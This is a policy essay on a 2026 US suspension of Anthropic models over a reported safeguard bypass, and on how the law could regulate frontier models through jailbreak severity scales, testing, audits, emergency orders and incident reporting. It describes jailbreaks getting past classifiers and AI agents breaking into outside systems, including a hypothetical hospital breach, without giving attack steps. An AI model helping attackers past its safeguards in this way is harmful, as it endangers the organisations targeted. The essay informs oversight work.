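On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. The government had approved each of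 that version's users and didn't need to rely on the safeguards.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix this behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right that defenders would be worse off. It is harder to say whether she was right about the fix, since the 99% figure covers only the reported technique. If press accounts during the talks were right that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, the officials accepted much less than they wanted.

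Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with CAISI's rejection of the first fixes, unless its researchers thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific:

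- Government testers will get early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

None of this specifies how well a safeguard must work. The department also kept the right to bring back the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

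### How bad is a jailbreak?

The trouble in June arose partly because developers and officials had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Within weeks, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the think tank CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process to assess jailbreaks.

Anthropic's scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

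- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- *Breadth* is how many different attack tasks it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result or if nobody can fix it soon, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, Anthropic stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

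CNAS also proposed four axes. *Universality* is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one field, or many fields. *Depth* is whether it works for one answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that an agent carries out. *Unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting help is, and *diffusion* is how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. Three of these closely match Anthropic's, but Anthropic's scale has no counterpart to depth, which is a real omission now that agents can run whole attacks. CNAS has no separate axis for the effort of turning a jailbreak into an attack, and doesn't combine its axes into a score.

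The table applies both schemes to Amazon's finding. The ratings are illustrative, and the last column marks where they depend on judgement.

| Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis | Rating of Amazon's finding | Judgement involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unlocks | Zero, or close to it: weaker models did the same | Large: relies on Anthropic's own retests |
| Breadth | Universality | Low to medium: several flaws, but all in one field and mostly one kind of task | Moderate: depends on how finely one divides tasks |
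| Ease of weaponization | None | Medium: little skill at prompting, but several manual steps afterwards | Large: the two considerations point in opposite directions |
| None | Depth | Low: no sign of a long attack by an agent | Moderate: the report is private |
| Discoverability | Diffusion | High: simple, and soon described in the press | Small, though few people knew of it on 11 June |

On Anthropic's scale, the result is CJS-0 because of the shortcut. CNAS's scheme gives no total, but it proposes stronger responses for higher risks. A jailbreak that many people can use to get help they could get elsewhere seems to call for a patch, the mildest response CNAS lists, rather than cutting off public access, the most severe.

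The severity rating depends almost entirely on the first row, capability gain. If the government's tests showed that Fable gave even slightly more help than other models, that score would no longer be zero. The other three axes would then count, including a high score for discoverability, and the finding could move up a level or more. Moussouris's argument against the order would also support a higher rating, since Anthropic lists a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon as a reason to raise a score. On the scale Anthropic wrote, its own defence in June, that weaker models could do the same, is enough by itself to bring the severity to zero. This is a reason to let somebody other than the developer do the scoring, as CNAS proposes, although uplift is a sensible thing to measure and Amazon, which reported the bypass, is helping to draft the scale.

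Neither scheme rates a jailbreak that hasn't been fully tested. By 12 June, Anthropic had compared Fable with a few other models, and the government hadn't accepted the comparison. The full results came 18 days later. An official who has to decide within hours needs to know what to do in the meantime, such as whether to limit the affected feature while testers reproduce the finding. CNAS's standing process would at least determine who reproduces it and on which models.

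In the published version, Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft and asks for comments. It doesn't appear to have revised the scale since, and there is no clear sign that the government or other developers have formally adopted it.

### Acting before there is a rule

The government's decision is easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a judgement about Fable. A major investor in Anthropic had reported a weakness in a publicly available model that its own developer described as exceptionally good at hacking. If the bypass had been as bad as Sacks said, a month of deliberation could have been disastrous. Unlike a successful attack on a power grid, a suspension can also be reversed.

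But it had drawbacks. Security teams in the United States and allied countries lost one of their best tools, and businesses like Legion had no warning. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and expressly disclaimed compulsory licensing. After 12 June, developers had reason to doubt how voluntary a government request was. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners when the administration asked, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't optimal.

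The lack of a standard also hurt the government, which couldn't easily show that it was treating Anthropic like any other company. The earlier feud had made people suspicious, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*).

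Anthropic doesn't object to the power itself. On the night of the order, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The administration has moved some way towards that position. Swift (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress on 14 July that the controls had been a step towards objective standards for all frontier models, and that he expected public rules for the industry.

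Whether Fable stayed online would have depended on the content of those rules. If they required a model to have no known bypass, Fable would have failed on the day of its release, because the UK AI Security Institute had already found one. Every other model the institute has tested would have failed too. If Anthropic's retests are right, Fable would probably have stayed online under a rule that prohibited only bypasses that give attackers substantially more than they can get elsewhere.

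## How strict a standard could the law set?

The public rules that Kessler expects would have to settle how far a model may fall short before its developer breaks the law. The strictest standard would forbid the model from ever giving dangerous help. A much more lenient one would require the developer only to do what its own safety framework promises. In between, a legislature could require a pass mark on a test, the state of the art, reasonable care, or benefits that outweigh the risks. Each of these six standards appears in a real law, bill or official document, and each gives a bad result in some cases.

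### A speed limit or a reasonable speed

Lawyers distinguish precise rules from open standards. A precise rule states in advance what people must do, such as staying under 75 miles an hour. An open standard sets a general requirement, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and a court decides afterwards what speed was reasonable on a particular road.

Montana has tried both a general standard and a numerical limit for driving speed. From December 1995, the state had no numerical daytime limit for cars and required only a speed that was "reasonable and proper" in the conditions. A patrolman ticketed a driver for doing 85 mph but couldn't say what speed would have been legal. The state's supreme court struck down the requirement in 1998 because it was too vague, and the legislature set a limit of 75 mph the next year.

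The legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained in 1992 that precise rules suit conduct that is common and much the same each time, while open standards suit conduct that is rare and varied. A precise rule takes more work to write, because legislators have to study the problem first, but it is then easier to follow and enforce. An open standard takes less work to write, but everyone who follows, enforces or applies it has to work out what it requires.

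A developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and each one differs from the last, which favours an open-ended standard. But a model answers billions of requests, and that volume favours a precise rule.

### No dangerous answers at all

A Chinese national standard in effect since November 2025 comes close to an absolute rule. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires services to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously seek "illegal and unhealthy information", and to answer all others. Apart from the word "obviously", neither duty leaves any room for mistakes.

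The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks suggest that no developer can meet such a requirement. If every developer were in breach, officials could choose whom to punish, and a company they disliked would have no defence.

American food law had a similar problem. In 1958, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the amount. Chemists later learned to detect much smaller traces, so the ban came to cover amounts that posed almost no risk. In 1996, Congress replaced the ban on pesticide residues with a requirement of "reasonable certainty" that they would cause no harm. A ban on dangerous answers would also become stricter as testers got better at finding bypasses, even if the models were no worse than before.

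An absolute rule makes more sense for things a developer fully controls. For example, a law could require a developer to run every answer through its classifier before sending it.

### China's pass mark

The Chinese standard doesn't require perfection in practice, since a model can give some wrong answers and still pass the test described in an appendix. The test's figures are unchanged from an earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.

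| | Questions the model should refuse | Questions the model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of the question bank | 500 | 500 |
| Minimum number per topic | 20 for each of 17 risks | 20 for each subject |
| Minimum number drawn for the test | 300 | 300 |
| Result needed to pass | At least 95% refused | At most 5% refused |

With 300 questions that a model should refuse and 300 that it should answer, the model can wrongly answer 15 and wrongly refuse 15 and still pass. The limit on wrongful refusals prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything, which would work under a law that counted only wrongful answers.

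Eight of the 17 risks concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and obscenity. The other nine are forms of discrimination. The questions that a model should answer cover related subjects, such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history, so a model that avoids all politics will fail. The 17 risks have little to do with weapons or hacking. The 2024 document included a warning to providers about the risk that people would use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it had no refusal test for this, and the 2025 version drops the chapter that contained the warning.

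A separate test covers a wider set of 31 risks, including breaches of privacy and copyright. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of them.

The 2025 document mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion, and it supports their registration with the authorities. CSET, which translated it, is unsure how well the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But another country could keep the two-sided test and write questions about weapons and cyberattacks instead.

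### What does a fixed test reward?

A developer could pass with perfect scores by training its model to refuse the 500 questions in its bank and answer everything else. The model would then refuse almost nothing that a real user is likely to ask.

The 2025 standard suggests building a bank of questions that cause risky answers, using it to improve the model and then testing the model again. This is a sensible way to train refusals, but the refusal test doesn't have to use questions that are new to the model, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. Monthly updates to the bank help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

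The developer may also choose the questions and mark the answers, since the 2024 document lets providers carry out their own assessments. Even an honest developer could benefit from luck. A model that refuses 93% of all such questions has about a 10% chance of refusing at least 95% of a new set of 300. If the developer tried five new sets and reported only the best result, the chance would be about 40%.

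A performance rule is only as good as its test, and companies with skilled engineers can learn exactly what a test leaves out. Seventeen years before the Volkswagen emissions scandal, American regulators settled with seven makers of heavy diesel engines. The engines had met the limits in the official test but polluted much more in steady motorway driving, which the test hardly covered. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash examined both cases in *The Law of the Test* (2017).

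A regulator could reduce the problem by writing the questions itself, keeping them secret and replacing them often. It would also have to decide how hard the questions should be. On OpenAI's collection of jailbreak prompts, GPT-6 Astra would meet a 95% standard in the most severe biology category (98.2%) but not in hacking (91.5%). It would probably meet the standard in both if the requests were plainly worded. A 95% standard therefore means little unless the law also specifies who writes the questions and how hard they try to fool the model.

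A pass mark of 95% may suit political content, where one bad answer does limited harm, but it is very loose for weapons. If a model has a 95% chance of refusing each dangerous question, someone who asks 20 different ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

### The state of the art

The EU's "state of the art" wording avoids fixed numbers, because the requirement gets stricter as safeguards improve.

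This works badly when the best methods aren't good enough. One of the best-defended systems that the UK AI Security Institute has tested took its experts a little over 7 hours to break. If no rival could do better, its developer would meet a state-of-the-art standard for safeguards, even if the model was so dangerous that nobody should release it with defences of that quality. (The EU adds a separate requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable.)

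"Best" can also mean several things. Among Anthropic's recent classifier designs, the one that refused the smallest share of harmless requests cost about eight times as much to run as the final system, and testers found more jailbreaks for it. No existing system would meet a rule that required the state of the art in every respect. Developers also keep the details of their safeguards secret, partly to hinder attackers, so a small company may not know what it has to match.

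### Reasonable care

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which courts apply to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. California's SB 1047 would have applied it to developers of frontier models. Early versions of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" about their models' safety, which critics thought nobody could give. In August 2024, legislators changed the bill to require developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

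Governor Newsom's main objections in his veto message the next month weren't about that phrase. He said that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security".

Courts have long experience with the standard of reasonable care. In 1932, the American judge Learned Hand held a company responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugboats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Many tugs had no radio then, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Following common practice is therefore not a complete defence. Reasonable care can also require a developer not to release a model, whereas a duty to use the best available safeguards may not require that.

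Hand later gave a formula for how much care is reasonable. A company should take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

The invented classifier that handled a billion requests shows how this would work. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs a customer $5.

| Change of setting | More harmless requests blocked | Cost to customers | More malicious requests stopped | Cost per malicious request stopped |
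|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient to middle | 900,000 | $4.5 million | 90 | $50,000 |
| Middle to strict | 9 million | $45 million | 9 | $5 million |

If the average malicious request that gets an answer causes $1 million of expected damage, reasonable care requires the middle setting but not the strict one. At $10 million, it requires the strict setting.

It is hard to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost because nobody knows the expected damage. A one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a pandemic that costs $1 trillion amounts to $1 million in expected damage. If the chance is one in 100,000, the figure is $10 million, and a precaution that seemed too expensive may be justified. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about a probability this small. Courts can judge the risk of road accidents more easily because there have been so many. After an AI catastrophe, a jury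 might also find that almost any missing precaution had been worth its cost.

### The Senate's version

Two years after the veto, US senators were discussing a similar nationwide duty. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs its commerce committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

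A bill under negotiation in the Senate would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't published the bill's text. They were also considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

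Those descriptions could lead to different laws. A developer can design a model with the goal of preventing catastrophe and still do it badly, whereas a duty to take reasonable steps concerns how well it does the job. In a negligence case, the injured person normally has to show, after the harm, that a company was careless. Under a power to request proof, a developer might have to show that it was careful even though nothing had gone wrong. This suits catastrophes, since a victim's lawsuit comes too late to prevent one, but it requires officials who can judge whether the proof is good enough.

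A "duty of care" doesn't always cover dangerous information. MeriTalk describes another proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would require chatbot developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to their *users*. That duty wouldn't cover harm to someone else whom a user attacked with a chatbot's help.

### Benefits that outweigh the risks

The FRONTIER Act's central test, by contrast, is a very open standard. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, nevertheless promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

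The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". The comparison takes account of the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk. This test matters most for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, because they would need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards meet it.

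Regulators weigh the benefits of drugs, and it makes sense to do the same for AI models, since one that helps cure a common disease deserves more tolerance than one that writes advertisements. But the bill compares *total* benefits with *total* risk, so large benefits can excuse a developer from taking a cheap precaution.

Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. A new safeguard would cost $100 million and halve the risk, saving $5 billion in expected losses. Under Hand's formula, leaving it out would be negligent. The bill's definition doesn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. (Other parts of the bill, such as the duty to explain how the developer uses accepted best practices, might still encourage it.)

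The comparison also leaves out who gains and who loses. A patient who takes a risky drug usually hopes to benefit from it, but most victims of a pandemic or cyberattack wouldn't be the developer's customers. The developer also has an incentive to be optimistic about its product's benefits.

Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised bill in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that can train a more powerful successor.

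### The developer's own framework

California and Illinois require developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. This is the easiest of the six standards to meet, because the developer chooses what to promise and can later change those promises. METR compared 12 company frameworks and found that all of them include a policy for making updates.

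Developers sometimes weaken their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its framework. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that significantly changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification, but it wouldn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

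A company could also comply without much thought. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the EU's Code and partly on California's law, that anyone may copy. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with those rules, and doesn't believe that it "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The sample helps companies see what a framework contains, but a careless company could just fill in the blanks.

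The FRONTIER Act offers a partial remedy by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for every framework and review them at least once a year. If those requirements were strict, the company's own plan would matter less.

### Hazard levels set by the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an anonymous proposal published in November 2026, would have the US government, rather than AI companies, set the limits. Defence, intelligence, health and other agencies, together with the national laboratories, would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then verify the safeguards.

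The models for this are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets for laboratories. At the lowest of the four biosafety levels, staff can work at an open bench. At the highest, for viruses such as Ebola, they need sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

A common scale would stop developers from setting themselves generous limits, as they can in California and, subject to the AI Office's objections, in the EU. It would also give companies a clearer target than "reasonable care". In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists defining harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in AI regulation.

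The comparison with viruses has limits, though. Ebola is about equally dangerous from one laboratory to another and from one year to the next. A model can become more dangerous when someone retrains it or gives it new tools, or less dangerous relative to the alternatives when other tools match its abilities. Laboratory staff also know that a sealed cabinet will contain a virus, but nobody has shown which safeguards are enough for a model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. The agencies might therefore define the top level and have no adequate safeguards to require for it, in which case they should require developers to delay release.

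In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a draft bill with similar ideas, the SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet government safety standards and let the commerce secretary block a release. They consider it stronger than the revised FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards, and the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence for each advanced model. They do not include the Senate negotiators' duty of care among the three bills they count as serious.

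Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. In that time, the length of cyber task that a frontier model can complete would grow about 14-fold at the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026. Agencies would have to define levels for models much more capable than any they could test while writing the definitions.

### Which standard suits which duty?

Coglianese and Lazer's work on management rules suggests choosing a type of rule based on how similar the regulated companies are and how easily a regulator can measure the result. If the companies are alike, one required design may suit all of them. If the result is easy to measure, a performance rule lets each company find the cheapest way to achieve it. A management rule is most useful when the companies differ and the result is hard to measure.

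Withholding dangerous information mostly fits that last description. Developers combine refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring in different ways and change them every few months. A regulator can measure how often a model refuses a list of questions, but not how it will respond to future attackers.

Some parts of the duty are easier to measure. A regulator could check how long a developer takes to halt a research model, how many days it needs to fix a reported bypass, or what share of a sample of harmless requests its model refuses. A law could set numerical limits for these and leave the rest to the company's plan. It could also require specific designs for familiar security measures, such as encrypting stored weights.

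There is some evidence that management rules work. Some American states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic pollution. In a 2007 paper, Lori Bennear found that factories in those states cut toxic releases by roughly 30% more than comparable factories elsewhere, but that the difference faded after about six years. The factories usually didn't have to carry out their plans, so a duty to follow the plan might work better. On the other hand, AI developers, unlike these factories, face attackers who look for whatever a plan missed.

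### One bypass, six verdicts

Suppose a developer's model refuses 98% of the dangerous questions in the official test and 1% of the harmless ones. Outside experts spent 1,500 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. After release, one attacker gets past the safeguards for an afternoon, and the model helps him break into a hospital's network. The hospital cancels two days of appointments and loses $4 million. The developer closes the attacker's account that evening and fixes the bypass the next day, as its framework promised.

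| Standard | Has the developer broken the law? | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous answers | Yes | Nothing the developer could have said in its defence |
| Pass mark | No | A refusal rate below 95%, or more than 5% of harmless questions refused |
| State of the art | Probably not | A better method, already known in the field, that would have stopped the attack |
| Reasonable care | Probably not | An affordable precaution that it had skipped, or an earlier warning that it had ignored |
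| Benefits outweigh risks | Almost certainly not | Evidence that the same bypass could have helped cause a catastrophe |
| Own framework | No | A promise to fix such a bypass within 12 hours |

The benefits test barely applies here, because the FRONTIER Act, like the state laws, counts only much larger harms as catastrophic. Under the hazard-level proposal, the result would depend on whether the developer had the safeguards required for its model's level.

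Suppose a researcher had reported the bypass three weeks before the attack and the developer had done nothing, though an engineer could have fixed it in a day. A court would very likely find that the developer had not taken reasonable care. The developer would still have passed the official test, and it would have complied with its framework unless it had promised there to act on such reports. Reasonable care is the best of the six standards for catching failures like this, which legislators are unlikely to foresee in detail.

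But reasonable care gives a developer little guidance when the report first arrives and the developer doesn't yet know whether the bypass is serious. A law could add a precise rule for this task, such as a deadline based on the bypass's severity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a severity scale in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, likens it to the system security teams already use to rate software flaws. A legislator could give developers two days to fix a bypass at the top of such a scale and a month for one near the bottom. If the bypass was severe, the developer that waited three weeks would then have broken a clear rule, and no court would have to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

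## Who would check compliance, and what would happen to violators?

A deadline for fixing a bypass does little unless someone finds out when a developer misses it. Government testers, auditors, the developer's own staff, outside researchers and the victims of an attack can all supply evidence, but they see different things at different times, and few of them can impose a penalty.

| Means | Who acts | Evidence | Possible sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
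|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Federal agencies | The unreleased model | None | Voluntary |
| Audit | A firm the developer hires | Records, staff and systems | State fines | Voluntary accord now; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
| Incident report | The developer, then state officials | The developer's own account | State fines for failing to report | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in January |
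| Outside report | A researcher | A working bypass | Bad publicity | The developer decides how to respond |
| Lawsuit | A victim or an attorney general | Documents and witnesses | Damages, penalties or a court order | Available, but courts have decided little |

### Testing before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested Fable's safeguards in June, already examines models before release. According to the accounting firm EY, the government announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI early access. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft as companies that have submitted models. CAISI can't block a release, whatever the results.

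President Trump set up a second scheme on 2 June with the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, and the NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, but the order sets no penalty for declining. The test measures only hacking, so it could miss a model that is dangerous only in biology.

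Officials presented the resulting framework to the companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework seems to cover closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. The company's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review, which should also reduce the danger from internal use for a few weeks. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, even though nobody can withdraw them after release.

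Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but no good reason to hide which models the framework covers or who gets early access. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

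The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies decide. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, though adding another assessment would take more time.

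The White House accord of 29 September relies on the companies to supervise themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised to monitor risks, set internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether these steps could later become law.

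*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the auditing commitment for December by signing a contract.

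### Bills to make testing compulsory

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in 2025 to create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House wouldn't act before the November elections, and Trump dismissed the urgency of federal rules.

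In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a law that would go much further than the accord he had signed. The law, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

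Amodei's outline is only a proposal, and Congress has passed neither the Hawley-Blumenthal bill nor the FRONTIER Act. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### An emergency order with a time limit

A test has little force if officials can't act on a bad result. In June 2026 they had to use export controls, whose legal basis many lawyers doubted. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would instead let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has three steps:

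1. The secretary issues a *provisional order*, which lapses after 45 days at most. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary may skip this if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The secretary may then issue a *final order* with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

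Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they couldn't use export controls for that purpose.

A developer couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order existed, except on constitutional grounds. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under this procedure they could have begun and ended without a judge examining them. Anthropic would at least have had a written account of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.

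### Who chooses the auditor?

The FRONTIER Act would add two kinds of audit to those that Illinois will require. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had "substantially complied" with their own safety frameworks. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. The verifier would therefore have to report weaknesses in a safety plan even if the compliance auditor had approved the company for following it.

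The verifier would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for softer wording first. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, who could then use the emergency procedure. The penalties for less urgent problems are weaker. A developer could be fined $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but the bill itself sets no fine for leaving a reported weakness in place. The department could close that gap when it writes the detailed rules, which must cover when developers have to fix weaknesses.

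A company that chooses its auditor can also replace it. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed the next year.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen part of a large group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the pollution limit, and that the factories they audited cut their pollution.

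The FRONTIER Act adopts only some of these protections. A compliance auditor and a developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. A verifier would have to show its independence from the AI industry. It would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. But each developer would choose its own verifier. Verifiers would have less reason to please developers if the Commerce Department assigned them, as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat.

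The accord offers even less protection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from strict qualifications, but the criticism is fair because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

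Licensed verifiers would also have broad immunity under the bill if a catastrophe followed. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the job without some protection, because one missed flaw could cost billions of dollars, but this much immunity means a careless verifier risks little except its licence.

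### What is an incident?

Auditors visit only from time to time, so officials also need developers to report what goes wrong. The state laws mostly require a report only after someone has suffered physical harm. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition for theft of model weights and loss of control, so it would cover a spy who secretly copied a model, and probably the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have 72 hours to report, and members of the public could submit reports too.

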